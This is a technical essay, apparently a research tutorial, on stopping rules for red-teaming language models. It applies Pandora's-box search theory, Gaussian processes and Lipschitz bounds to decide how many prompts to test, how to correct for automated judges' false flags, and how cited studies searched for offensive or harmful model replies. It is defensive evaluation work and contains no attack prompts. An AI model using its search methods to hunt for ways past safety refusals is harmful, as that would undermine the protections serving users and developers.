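The search model lets the searcher take only one box, but most developers can block as many families as they like, so each family is a separate decision and the order no longer matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the language model often gives dangerous doses. Blocking all questions about medicines is worth $3,000 if it does, and costs users $1,000 in lost answers if it doesn't. Blocking without testing earns 0.3 × $3,000 − 0.7 × $1,000 = $200 on average. If testing settles the question, the developer blocks only when it is worthwhile and earns an average of $900 minus the cost of the tests. Testing is therefore worth up to $700, or 175 test answers at $4 each. If the tests would cost more than that, the developer should block the topic without testing.

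### When the judge is wrong

A judge's misses and false alarms also distort the failure rate. Let t be the share of harmful responses that a judge flags, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The failure rate the evaluator will measure, on average, is

measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

When nearly all responses are harmless, even a small f can make a large share of the flags false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flags are false. Sampling a prompt repeatedly also makes it more likely to receive a false flag. If f is 1%, 300 responses to a perfectly safe prompt have a 95% chance of producing at least one flag, so the prompt looks the same as one with a real harm probability of 1%. If f is 0.1%,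 the chance is still 26%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five attack methods against four open models and had people label 6,642 of the responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%. On one model, an attack method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per prompt appeared most successful but came last after a correction for false flags.

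Four other judges did little better than chance at separating the real failures from the false ones, so a second automated judge is a poor way to check the first. This doesn't show that judges are useless in general, because the sample left out plain refusals, which are common and easy to judge. Agreement between judges isn't reliable either, since on some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are real and the mistakes are independent, it takes 13 flags to be 95% sure that at least one is real. Mistakes on the same prompt are probably not independent, so 13 may be too few.

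An evaluator who knows t and f can solve the equation above for the true rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 5,000 responses, or 2%, and is known to catch 90% of failures and to flag 1.5% of harmless responses. The true failure rate is then (0.02 − 0.015)/(0.9 − 0.015), or about 0.56%. About 28 of the responses are therefore failures. The judge caught about 25 of them, and its other 75 or so flags are false.

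*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating t and f from responses that both people and the judge have labelled, and including the uncertainty of those estimates in the result. This uncertainty can be large. If the estimate of f comes from 15 false flags in 1,000 harmless responses, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.5%, and the true failure rate anywhere from 0 to 1.3%. The judge's accuracy may also vary from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both fail half the time, and a judge that labels about 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured failure rate is 60% for one model, where most of the judge's mistakes are false flags, and 46% for the other, where most are missed failures.

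Paying a person to read the flagged responses is often better. At $4 each, reading all 100 costs $400 and shows which 25 are real failures. If the 5,000 attempts cost 7 cents each, the total including review is $750, or $30 per confirmed failure. Having the pharmacist read all 5,000 responses would also find the three failures that the judge missed, but would cost more than $700 per failure. For the stopping rule, c should include the expected cost of review, which raises it from 7 to 15 cents here, and p should be the chance of a *confirmed* failure, about 0.5%.

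Even reading every flag may be unnecessary. Fisch and colleagues study a similar problem, in which a noisy estimate is always available and an accurate one takes extra resources. Their method gets the accurate estimate only when it might change the choice enough to justify those resources. It matched the results of always getting the accurate estimate, while getting it far less often. Similarly, an evaluator who has confirmed a failure worth $1,000 and cares only about the worst failure need not pay a pharmacist to check a flag that could be worth at most $200.

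Human labels can be wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when evaluators treat human labels as the truth, they measure how often the judge agrees with the person, and the person's errors carry over into the correction. If the human error rates are known, evaluators can correct for them in the same way, provided the person and the judge err independently. That condition might fail if, for example, a response states a wrong dose confidently enough to fool both.

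### Where the numbers come from

Costs are the easier numbers to get. Fisch and colleagues take theirs from a published price list for AI services and find that an accurate estimate costs between 1.6 and more than 7,000 times as much as a cheap one, depending on the task. A price list leaves out the cost of having people review responses, which made up more than half of the $750 above.

Severity is harder to measure because many judges' scales grade something else. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated responses from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance without reservations. These ratings measured the model's willingness to help, so instructions that would never work could still get a 5. An evaluator who converted the ratings into dollars would assign the same value to a useless answer rated 5 as to a dangerous one.

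For a single kind of test, though, the evaluator doesn't need a dollar value. Kalayci and colleagues note that only the ratio of cost to value matters, so the evaluator only has to say how many tests a find is worth. They ran experiments with ratios from 0.002 to 0.0002, meaning a find was worth 500 to 5,000 tests. For people who can't settle on a ratio, they offer a version that stops once an answer reaches a chosen quality. In red-teaming, the search could stop once a failure reached a harm score of, for example, 0.7, but it would never end if the model never failed that badly.

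The evaluator can also start from c/p and ask the people who commissioned the testing whether they would pay that much to find one more failure. They may easily agree to pay $100 to find another wrong dose, and refuse to pay $4,000 to find a failure on a topic where only one response in a thousand is harmful, even if they cannot put a figure on the harm.

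## Updating the odds when one result informs another

If a box is correlated with others, Pandora also learns about them when she opens it. Weitzman thought it plausible that such a box is worth opening earlier than its own contents would justify, but it seemed difficult to him to turn this into a simple rule "except in the most elementary cases". Some of those cases are close to what an evaluator faces.

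### A shared weakness

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a weakness that makes each prompt in family A fail half the time, and that otherwise none of them fails. Each prompt still has a 5% chance of failing, a failure is still worth 100, and a test still costs 1. But a clean result now makes the weakness less likely, and with it a failure on every other prompt. By Bayes' rule, the chance of the weakness after n clean results is

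0.1 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.9)

| Clean results so far | Chance of the weakness | Chance that the next test fails | Average find from the next test | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 5 | 80 |
| 1 | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2.63 | 62 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.35 | 26 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.68 | −0.32 |

After three clean results, the next test costs more than it finds on average, so the evaluator stops. This plan earns 5.88 on average.

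An evaluator who treated the prompts as independent would keep testing until one failed or the prompts ran out. With fifty prompts, this plan earns about 74 if they are independent, but with the shared weakness it loses about 35, because nine times out of ten the evaluator pays for fifty tests on a family that contains no failures.

The calculation compares stopping only with running one more test, which is enough for this family. A failure ends the search because nothing is worth more than 100, so the evaluator reaches later tests only after more clean results. Each clean result lowers the odds further, so once one test isn't worth its fee, no later test can be. *The Staged Pandora's Box* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that stopping by reservation values is exactly optimal under forward closure, which means roughly that once the rule's criterion for stopping is met,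 no further result would reverse it.

### One failure among ten prompts

Suppose a user reports that the model gave a dangerous dose for one of ten drugs but can't remember which. The evaluator has one prompt for each drug and knows that exactly one of them fails. Finding the failure is worth 100, and each test costs 3.

Each clean result is a reason to continue testing, because it raises the reservation value of the remaining prompts. The first prompt has a 1 in 10 chance of being the one that fails, so its reservation value is 100 − 3/0.1 = 70. If it is clean, the chance for each of the others rises to 1 in 9 and their reservation value rises to 73. A second clean result raises it to 76. If the first nine prompts are all clean, the evaluator is certain that the last one fails, and its reservation value is 97.

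Looking only one test ahead can also make the evaluator stop too early. Suppose the evaluator already has a find worth 75 from elsewhere. The first of the ten tests would improve on it by 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 on average, which is less than the fee of 3, so the one-step comparison recommends stopping. But an evaluator who keeps testing until the failure turns up is certain to gain 25 and needs 5.5 tests on average, which cost 16.5, leaving an average profit of 8.5. The evaluator should therefore skip this family only if the existing find is worth at least 100 − 16.5 = 83.5, rather than the one-step threshold of 70.

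Most evaluators won't know whether a failure exists. If there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the ten prompts fails, and otherwise none does, each clean result raises the chance that the next test finds a failure, from 5% at the start to 9% after nine tests. Over the same nine tests, the chance that the family contains a failure falls from 50% to 9%. The evaluator therefore has more reason to run the next test even while becoming more confident that the family is safe.

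So clean results are a reason to stop when the correlation comes from a shared fault that makes prompts fail together, but a reason to continue when it comes from a fixed number of failures hidden among the prompts. Shared faults, such as giving everyone the adult dose, are probably more common in language models.

### Paying for information

The shared-weakness example confirms Weitzman's hunch about correlated boxes. Suppose the evaluator can also ask a harmless question that costs 1 and reveals for certain whether the model has the weakness. The answer is never a failure, so the question has a reservation value of −1, and an evaluator who goes by reservation values never asks it. An evaluator who asks it can skip the family 90% of the time. In the other 10%, finding a failure takes about two tests and earns 98 after their cost. The average profit is 0.1 × 98 − 1 = 8.8, compared with 5.88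 without the question.

Another question might cost the same and have the same odds for its own answers but be unrelated to the weakness, so asking it would waste the fee. Vu and colleagues use a pair of examples like this to prove that no rule that considers only each box's separate odds can always be optimal.

A rule based on one number per option still works if results are correlated only within each family. *Searching in the Dark and Learning Where to Look* (Malladi, 2023) describes a case that economists have solved, in which items of the same visible type share the same unknown odds and different types are independent. Vu and colleagues prove a similar result for options that the searcher explores in stages. In red-teaming, each family's number is the value of the best find so far at which the evaluator would be indifferent between leaving the family alone and testing it for as long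 as that is worthwhile. The evaluator tests the family with the highest number, recalculates that number after each result, and stops when the best find is at least as large as every family's number. For the family with one failure in ten prompts, the number starts at 83.5. For the shared weakness, it is the number in the last column of the table, because odds that only fall give no extra reason to continue.

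Suppose the evaluator faces the shared weakness in family A and one remaining prompt in family B, with a reservation value of 35. The evaluator tests A twice. If both results are clean, A's number is 26, so the evaluator tests B next. If B is also clean, the evaluator returns to A for a third test and then stops. This order earns 12.29 on average, about 0.02 more than finishing A before testing B. The gain is tiny, but under Weitzman's assumptions an evaluator would never have a reason to leave a family and return to it.

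Families of prompts are unlikely to be independent, since a framing that gets past a model's refusals on one topic may work on others. Vu and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 2 × H × ε, where H is the number of tests available and ε is a limit on how much, on average, one result changes the value of testing all the other families. The bound is only useful if the families share very little. With 100 tests and an ε of 0.05, it is 10, which is most of the 12.29 the evaluator hoped to gain.

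### Why there is no general rule

When boxes are independent, the evaluator only has to remember which ones are still closed and the best find so far, but when they are correlated, every past result may matter. Twenty prompts, each untested, clean or failed, can be in about 3.5 billion combinations.

The correlations can also be arbitrarily complex. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019), in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*, point out that the contents of the first few boxes could encode the location of the best one. Ten yes-or-no results can identify one prompt among 1,024, so a searcher who knew the code would need only eleven tests. A searcher trying to learn the code from past searches would need to have seen the same combination of results before.

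A good policy therefore has to choose some tests for what they may find and others for what they reveal about the remaining tests. *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2021) shows that finding an approximately optimal policy is as hard as approximately solving the Uniform Decision Tree problem. In that problem, a searcher must identify the true explanation from a list of equally likely ones, using as few tests as possible on average. Whether a fast method can always get within a constant factor of the best answer was still an open question in 2025.

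Chawla and colleagues therefore compared their method with an easier benchmark, the best policy that fixes the order of the boxes in advance but can stop at any point, depending on what it has found. When the boxes are independent, fixing the order doesn't make the best policy any worse, because Weitzman's order never changes during the search.

### Weitzman's rule with updated odds

Chawla and colleagues proved that their method costs at most 9.22 times as much as this target. The method was complicated, and Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, found that a version of the original rule does better. They consider a shopper who wants to minimise the price paid plus the fees for finding out prices. The reservation value σ of a box is then the mirror image of r, where v is the price inside:

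E[max(σ − v, 0)] = c

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Calculate σ for every box from the current joint odds.
2. Open the box with the lowest σ.
3. If the price inside is no higher than σ, take it and stop.
4. Otherwise, set the fee for that box to zero, so that the shopper can return to it later. Update the joint odds and go back to step 1.

The shopper can update in two ways. A partial update uses only the fact that the search has not stopped, so if σ was $20, the shopper learns that the price was above $20 and ignores whether it was $30 or $300. A full update uses the exact price. With partial updates, the shopper can work out the whole search order in advance, because every search still going at a given step has used the same information.

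The algorithm is easiest to follow when each test either finds a failure or doesn't, and the evaluator keeps testing until one is found. A failure then counts as a price of zero and a clean result as an infinite price. This makes σ equal to c/p and the two kinds of update identical. Suppose the model has exactly one of ten equally likely weaknesses, and the evaluator has four prompts that cost 1 each.

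| Prompt | Weaknesses that make it fail | σ at the start | σ after a clean result on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 to 5 | 2 | – |
| E | 2 to 5 | 2.5 | infinite |
| F | 6 to 8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| G | 9 and 10 | 5 | 2.5 |

A clean result on D rules out every weakness that E could reveal, so the algorithm skips E, which initially looked like the second-best prompt, and goes on to F and then G. It needs 1.7 tests on average, compared with 2.2 for an evaluator who follows the starting order of D, E, F and G.

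Gergatsouli and Tzamos prove that with partial updates the total cost is at most 4.428 times that of the best fixed-order policy, and with full updates at most 5.828 times. Full updates use more information but have the weaker guarantee because the paper carries out its tighter analysis only for partial updates. Its simpler proof gives 5.828 for both versions, so the gap is not evidence that full updates perform worse.

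In *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) lowered the factor to 4. Their algorithm solves an optimisation problem to decide how much weight to give each box, then draws a random order that favours boxes with more weight. It stops when the total spent on opening boxes reaches about half the lowest price found so far. No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4 unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

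### What the guarantees are worth to an evaluator

An evaluator wants to maximise the value of a find minus the cost of the tests. For a method that finds the exact optimum, this is the same as the shopper's problem, because the evaluator can count a missing find as a loss of 100 and minimise losses plus the cost of the tests. But a plan whose total cost is within a factor of 4 of the minimum can be very bad when measured by profit.

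The shared-weakness example shows how little the guarantee rules out. The best plan earns 5.88, which in the shopper's terms is a cost of about 94. Testing nothing costs 100, and running all fifty prompts, which loses 35 on average, costs 135. Both are far below four times 94, so the guarantee doesn't exclude either of them.

For maximising, Chawla and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, even when the benchmark is only the best plan that chooses its whole set of tests in advance. The hard cases in their proof resemble the red-teaming of a fairly safe model, because there is usually nothing to find and the average prize is barely more than the cost of a thorough search.

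This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems are easier. The shared-weakness example can be solved with a calculator. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial on the family of decision rules that includes Weitzman's, lists correlation among several complications that the basic theory doesn't cover. In most of them, one can still define an index like the reservation value and expect it to give a strong policy, though not an optimal one. An evaluator can therefore reasonably recalculate the reservation values after every result and follow them. The main dangers, both seen above, are skipping a test that would be worth running for its information and stopping just before the odds improve.

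### Where the joint odds come from

All these methods assume that the searcher knows the joint distribution of the results or can draw samples from it. Each sample contains a result for every box. The partial-update version can learn a good policy from a manageable number of samples, as long as the fees don't differ too much, but the full-update version needs the whole distribution.

An evaluator who hopes to stop testing a new model early won't have even one complete set of results for it. The nearest substitute is a record of how earlier models did on the same prompts, but there may be few such models. If one model in ten has a certain weakness, there is a 12% chance that none of twenty earlier models had it. The new model may also differ from all of them.

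Knowing how often single prompts fail is not enough. Each of these three assumptions gives every prompt in a family a 5% chance of failing:

| Chance of the weakness | Share of prompts that fail if it is present | When the evaluator stops if every result is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | After 3 tests |
| 50% | 10% | After 21 tests |
| 100% | 5% | When the prompts run out |

The severity is 100 and the cost is 1 in every row. To choose between the rows, the evaluator needs to know how failures cluster. If one earlier model in ten failed about half of the family and the others failed none of it, the first row fits. If half of the models failed about a tenth of it, the second row fits. An evaluator without records of earlier models has to assume a pattern, for instance with a Gaussian process, which derives the correlation between two prompts from the distance between them.

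## Using distance between prompts as the correlation

A Gaussian process treats the prompts' harm scores as random quantities that together follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to many quantities. Before testing, the evaluator gives each prompt an expected score and a standard deviation, which describes how far the real score might be from the expected one. The evaluator also chooses a kernel, a formula that converts the distance between two prompts' embeddings into a correlation between their scores.

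Most kernels have a length-scale ℓ, which sets how far the correlation reaches. In the simplest kernel of the widely used Matérn family, two prompts at distance d have

correlation = exp(−d/ℓ)

At a distance d of 0.1, the correlation is 0.9 if ℓ is 0.95, but only 0.5 if ℓ is 0.144. The encoder determines d, but the right value of ℓ depends on how the model under test behaves, and the embeddings contain no information about that.

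### What one result changes

Suppose two prompts have the same expected score m, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ. If the first scores y₁, the second has

new expected score = m + ρ(y₁ − m)

new variance = s²(1 − ρ²)

Say the evaluator expects questions about medicines to score 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and one of them then scores 0.7. For an untested question whose score has a correlation of 0.9 with that one's, the expected score rises to 0.64 and the standard deviation falls to 0.087.

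The same formulas can rule out a real failure. Suppose the model correctly answers the question about an adult's dose of paracetamol, for a score of 0, and the kernel gives the infant question a correlation of 0.9 with it. The infant question's expected score then falls to 0.01. A wrong dose scoring 0.7 would be almost eight standard deviations above that, so the Gaussian process assigns it almost no probability.

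The variance formula doesn't contain y₁, so a refusal and a dangerous answer reduce the uncertainty about nearby prompts by the same amount. When there are several results, the software weights each one to allow for the overlap between them. If two tested prompts and an untested one all have correlations of 0.5 with each other, each result gets a weight of 1/3, whereas a single result would get 1/2.

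### The stopping rule

With a Gaussian process, the expected improvement from a test has an exact formula. For a prompt with expected score μ and standard deviation s, and a best score so far of y, it is

EI(y) = (μ − y) Φ(z) + s φ(z), where z = (μ − y)/s

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to the left of z. Suppose the best score is 0.7, a harm score of 1 is worth $1,000, and a test costs $4, or 0.004 in harm score. The question with a correlation of 0.9 to the failure is worth testing because its expected improvement is 0.013, which is more than the test costs. A question on an untouched topic, whose expected score is still 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, has an expected improvement of only 0.00008, so it isn't worth testing.

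The second figure is so small partly because a bell curve allows very little chance of extreme scores. A prompt that has a 1% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0 would improve on 0.7 by 0.003 on average. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation puts the average improvement at less than a trillionth. Modeling scores with a Gaussian process can therefore introduce a bias against rare catastrophes that Weitzman's rule doesn't have on its own.

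In 2024, Xie and colleagues proposed using Weitzman's reservation values with a Gaussian process. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, studied the stopping rule that goes with them. Applied to red-teaming, the procedure is:

1. Test a few prompts and fit the Gaussian process to their scores.
2. For each untested prompt, find the reservation value r at which EI(r) equals the cost of the test.
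3. Stop if no reservation value is higher than the worst failure found so far.
4. Otherwise, test the prompt with the highest r, update the Gaussian process and return to step 2.

The 2026 paper covers searches for low values, such as a classifier's error rate, so its index g, like the shopper's σ, is the equivalent of r for minimisation. The search stops when no untested option has a g below the lowest value found. An evaluator who wants high harm scores can minimise the negative of the harm score. Then g equals −r, and the paper's rule becomes step 3.

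A prompt's r is the best score so far at which its expected improvement would equal its cost, so the evaluator can also apply the stopping rule without calculating any r, by stopping exactly when no untested prompt has an expected improvement greater than its cost.

The reservation values still matter for choosing the next test, because they take its price into account. For example, suppose one prompt is close to known failures and has an expected score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, on an arbitrary scale. Another is in unexplored territory and has an expected score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If a test costs 0.2, their reservation values are 0.60 and 0.49, so the evaluator tests the prompt near the known failures first. If a test costs 0.001, the values are 0.99 and 2.72, so the evaluator tests the unexplored one first. A common alternative is to choose the prompt with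 the most expected improvement per dollar, but when all tests cost the same, that method picks the same prompt whatever the cost.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses correlations to update its estimates after each result but chooses each test as if the remaining uncertainties were unrelated. It therefore never runs a test only for what it would reveal about other prompts. They expect the method to work best when correlations are not decisive.

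### Two prompts

A small example shows how much the value of a second test depends on the correlation. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the expected score, both prompts start with an expected score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first test produces a score of 0, and a second test would cost 0.2. The second prompt's expected score stays at 0 for any correlation ρ, but its standard deviation falls to √(1 − ρ²). When the expected score equals the best score found so far, the expected improvement is 0.399 times the standard deviation.

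| Correlation | Standard deviation of the second prompt | Expected improvement | Reservation value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.174 | −0.05 | Stop |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.345 | 0.35 | Continue |

An evaluator who assumes a correlation of 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 stops too early and loses an average profit of 0.145. Assuming 0.5 when the true value is 0.9 reduces average profit by only 0.026, because the evaluator runs one test that is not quite worth running. The break-even correlation is about 0.865.

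### What the theorem guarantees

Xie and colleagues proved in 2026 that the procedure does no worse, on average, than stopping after the first test, where performance is the highest harm score found minus the total cost of the tests. This holds because the procedure runs another test only if the expected improvement in the highest score is at least the cost of that test.

This guarantee is weak, since an evaluator who always stops after one test also meets it. A guarantee that holds for every cost per test can't be much stronger, because stopping at once is the best plan when each test costs more than the whole range of possible scores. The guarantee also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the scores correctly. In the two-prompt example, the evaluator who assumes a correlation of 0.5 when the true value is 0.9 does worse on average than one who stops after the first test.

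By the theorem, the average total cost is at most the cost of the first test plus the average gap between the first score and the best possible one. Harm scores differ by at most 1, so if each test costs 0.004, the search takes at most 251 tests on average. The corresponding limit that holds with 95% probability is 5,020 tests, which is too loose for planning a week's work.

### How the rule performed

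The experiments in the 2026 paper are more encouraging than the theorem, though none searched for model failures. Some used artificial functions drawn from a Gaussian process, so the assumptions held exactly. With eight input dimensions, the rule did almost as well as stopping each run at the best point in hindsight.

In other experiments, Xie and colleagues compared seven stopping rules, including their own, in searches for good settings for training neural networks. They used a benchmark called LCBench, which has 2,000 settings for each of 35 datasets, and scored each rule by the final error plus the cost of the search. Depending on the cost of a test, their rule was among the best three on 21 to 26 datasets when they chose tests by reservation value, and on 24 to 28 when they chose by expected improvement per unit of cost. A rule ranked at random would be in the top three on 15 datasets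 on average. On two of three image datasets in another benchmark, two simpler rules did better than theirs, including one that stops when the best result hasn't changed for five tests.

The stopping rule also depends on how the evaluator chooses the tests. The rule ended 584 of 600 runs before a cap of 200 tests when used with either of its own two selection methods, but it often didn't stop with two other common methods.

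The rule tended to do worse on LCBench datasets where validation error, which guided the search, was a poor predictor of the error used in the final comparison, which was measured on different data. On the 14 datasets where the rule missed the top three at the middle price, the best 20 settings by each measure overlapped by 36% on average, compared with 84% on the other 21. Red-teaming has the same problem when an automated judge guides the search but a pharmacist's verdict is what matters.

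Another limit is that the experiments had no random noise in their results, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The number of dimensions also matters. No method beat random search on artificial 32-dimensional functions in the 2024 experiments by Xie and colleagues when every test needed the same resources. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, although real prompts may vary along far fewer.

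### Searching for model failures

Researchers used Gaussian processes for red-teaming before this stopping rule existed. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) started from large pools of possible user messages and computed an embedding for each. They tested a random sample and fitted a Gaussian process to the results. They then chose batches of messages with high expected improvement, minus a penalty for repeating the wording of earlier finds. A classifier rated each reply's offensiveness from −1 to 1, and any rating above 0 counted as a failure.

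Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, a small open chatbot, which they tested 20,000 times with each method. The table gives the share of tests that produced an offensive reply.

| Pool of messages | Random choice | Gaussian process | Most offensive messages first | Gaussian process that also uses the message's offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model Bloom | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
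| Written by the language model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% |
| ConvAI2 (small talk) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% |

The Gaussian process found between 2 and 13 times as many failures as random choice. On the first pool, at seven cents a test, that would lower the cost of finding each failure from $8.75 to 68 cents. But sending the most offensive messages first, without a Gaussian process, did better than the embeddings alone on three of the five pools. Combining offensiveness with the embeddings helped a lot on the two pools written by language models but hardly at all on the other three.

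A second version, which also replaced words in the messages, raised the failure rate on the first pool to 39.1%. Lee and colleagues also tested two chatbots based on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 tests each. The Gaussian process raised the failure rate from 35.5% to 76.3% on one and from 10.7% to 40.4% on the other.

These searches stopped after a fixed number of tests and aimed to find many failures rather than the worst one. When calculating expected improvement, the researchers capped earlier scores at 0, the cutoff for a failure, so finding a severe failure didn't raise the score that the next test had to beat. An evaluator who added the stopping rule to this search would first have to say how much each additional failure is worth.

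The approach is still in use. *Chatter Attack* (2026) uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement to find prompts that make a model waste computing resources. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is a closer successor to the 2023 work. It fits the Gaussian process to the results of earlier models before testing a new one. Its search tests the input with the most uncertain score among those the Gaussian process predicts will fail.

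With 100 tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% of the reasoning questions the search selected produced a wrong answer, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. For school mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%. The results were less consistent when another model wrote new questions guided by the search. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the reasoning questions from the best guided method, compared with 5.1% of those written without guidance. But Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 26.0% of the reasoning questions from one guided method, compared with 30.3% of those written without guidance. None of these searches looked for harmful behaviour, and all ran to a fixed budget.

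Huang and colleagues also tested whether embeddings are a good source of correlations. They estimated how often Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with people about whether content was harmful, using only 1% of the items in each of four collections. Correlations calculated from other models' results on the same items gave more accurate estimates than random sampling on all four. Correlations based on embeddings gave less accurate estimates than random sampling on two of the four, in both versions they tried. On one of these two, a collection of chatbot conversations, the embedding-based estimates were off by 10 and 12.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for random sampling and 0.2 for the estimate based on other models. So an evaluator who has results from comparable earlier models on the same prompts should use them before relying on distance. The models need to be comparable because the error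 grew by up to 100 times with badly matched ones.

Similarity between prompts carries some information about harmful answers. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, sent 5,694 safety test prompts to two small models, five times each. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failures, but 790 of these failed at least once when tried 150 more times each. These hidden failures were 2.4 times as common among the tenth of the 4,923 prompts whose embeddings were most similar to those of known failures as among all 4,923. With Gemma 3n E4B, they were 1.7 times as common, and picking the longest prompts worked almost as well.

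This supports using similarity to decide where to test next, but similarity is a weak basis for deciding when to stop. A tenth of the prompts have 2.4 times the average rate of hidden failures, so they contain 24% of those failures. An evaluator who tested only those prompts more deeply would miss the other 76%.

### When nearly every score is zero

The search for hidden failures in Qwen began with 771 prompts that had already failed. But red-teaming a fairly safe model may produce hundreds of zeros and nothing else, and a Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates can then become far too low.

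Software usually sets the length-scale by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed scores most probable. Suppose both prompts in the two-prompt example have now scored exactly 0. That is twice as probable under a correlation of 0.9 as under 0.5, and 19 times as probable under 0.999. The probability keeps rising as the correlation approaches 1, so the best-fitting length-scale is infinite. Karvonen and Oates (2022) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that this happens for a wide class of kernels whenever noiseless results all differ from their expected values by the same amount, even with only two results. The fitted Gaussian process then predicts every other score with complete certainty, so expected improvement is zero everywhere and the stopping rule ends the search.

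The zeros may come from a model with no failures, in which case stopping is right. But if 1% of the prompts in a pool fail, in small pockets scattered among the others, a hundred randomly chosen tests have a 37% chance of missing all of them. The evaluator could not then tell this model from a safe one by its scores, yet maximum likelihood would choose the smooth explanation. When the model does have failures, that choice leads to stopping too early, which was the worse mistake in the two-prompt example.

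Real scores may not all be exactly zero, and a single failure makes the fitted length-scale finite. It can still be too long if most results are zeros. It can also be unstable, and Karvonen and Oates show that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the predictions.

The usual repairs only partly help. Xie and colleagues noticed that the fitted settings fluctuate early in a search and cause false stops, so in their main experiments they ignored the stopping rule for the first 20 tests. This helps when the early scores vary, as error rates do, but if all the early scores are zero, 20 of them are as misleading as two. Allowing for random noise in the scores makes the predictions less sensitive to small changes, but Karvonen and Oates found in numerical tests that the length-scale still became infinite if they assumed enough noise. Estimating the expected score or the standard deviation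 along with the length-scale doesn't solve the problem either. A prior distribution on the length-scale keeps it finite, but the evaluator's choice of prior then largely determines the estimate and therefore when the search stops.

An evaluator can at least make that choice explicit by calculating which length-scales would justify stopping. In the two-prompt example, stopping is right only if the correlation is above 0.865, which at a distance of 0.1 means a length-scale above 0.69. A run of clean results can't show that the length-scale is that long, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier models' scores on the same prompts or pilot tests that measure the correlation directly.

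## Stopping on a worst-case bound

An evaluator with no earlier models to compare and no pilot data has little basis for choosing a length-scale. One alternative is to assume only a Lipschitz bound, without assigning probabilities to scores. Under this bound, the harm scores of two prompts at distance d differ by at most L times d. If L is 2 and a prompt scores 0.1, another prompt at distance 0.15 scores at most 0.4. Malladi derives the best way to search, and when to stop, for an evaluator who knows only this bound.

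### A penalty for what the search misses

The searcher in Malladi's model has no probabilities, so it cannot maximise average profit and instead judges each plan by its worst possible result. This criterion alone would rule out testing. If the evaluator wants only a good find at a low cost, the worst case is that there is nothing to find and the fee for every test is wasted.

Malladi avoids this by also penalising the searcher for the best item left undiscovered. In one of the paper's examples, a startup chooses a design while a strong competitor explores the same possibilities, and the startup earns little if the competitor finds a much better one. Developers of language models face something similar, because users and attackers keep trying prompts after the evaluator stops. For a red-teamer, the best item missed is the worst failure left for those people to find. The simplest version of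 the loss is

loss = highest possible score of any prompt − best find + cost of the tests

The highest possible score is the highest score consistent with L and the results so far. A test can now be worth running even if its result is clean, because a clean result limits how high nearby untested prompts can score.

### Planning under a ceiling

Suppose the prompts vary along a single attribute, such as how indirectly they make a request, which runs from 0 to 1. The evaluator has tested the prompts at the two ends, and both scored 0.1. Each further test costs 0.05, in units of harm score. Every tested prompt i limits the score of an untested prompt x, and the lowest of these limits is the ceiling on x, which Malladi calls the upper envelope:

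ceiling(x) = min over i of [score of i + L × distance from x to i], or 1 if that is smaller

If L is 1.6, the ceiling rises from 0.1 at each end to 0.9 in the middle. Malladi proves that all the prompts could score at their ceilings at once, so L and the results alone can't justify a lower ceiling. The search window contains the prompts whose ceiling is at least as high as the best find. Tests outside it can't produce a better find or reduce the possible miss, which is the highest ceiling minus the best find.

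When all tests cost the same, the evaluator proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate the ceiling and the search window.
2. For each number k, starting from 0, find the k prompts that divide the window most evenly.
3. Work out the loss from running those k tests if every one of them scores the same as the best find so far. Choose the k with the smallest loss.
4. If that k is 0, stop. Otherwise run one of the k tests and return to step 1.

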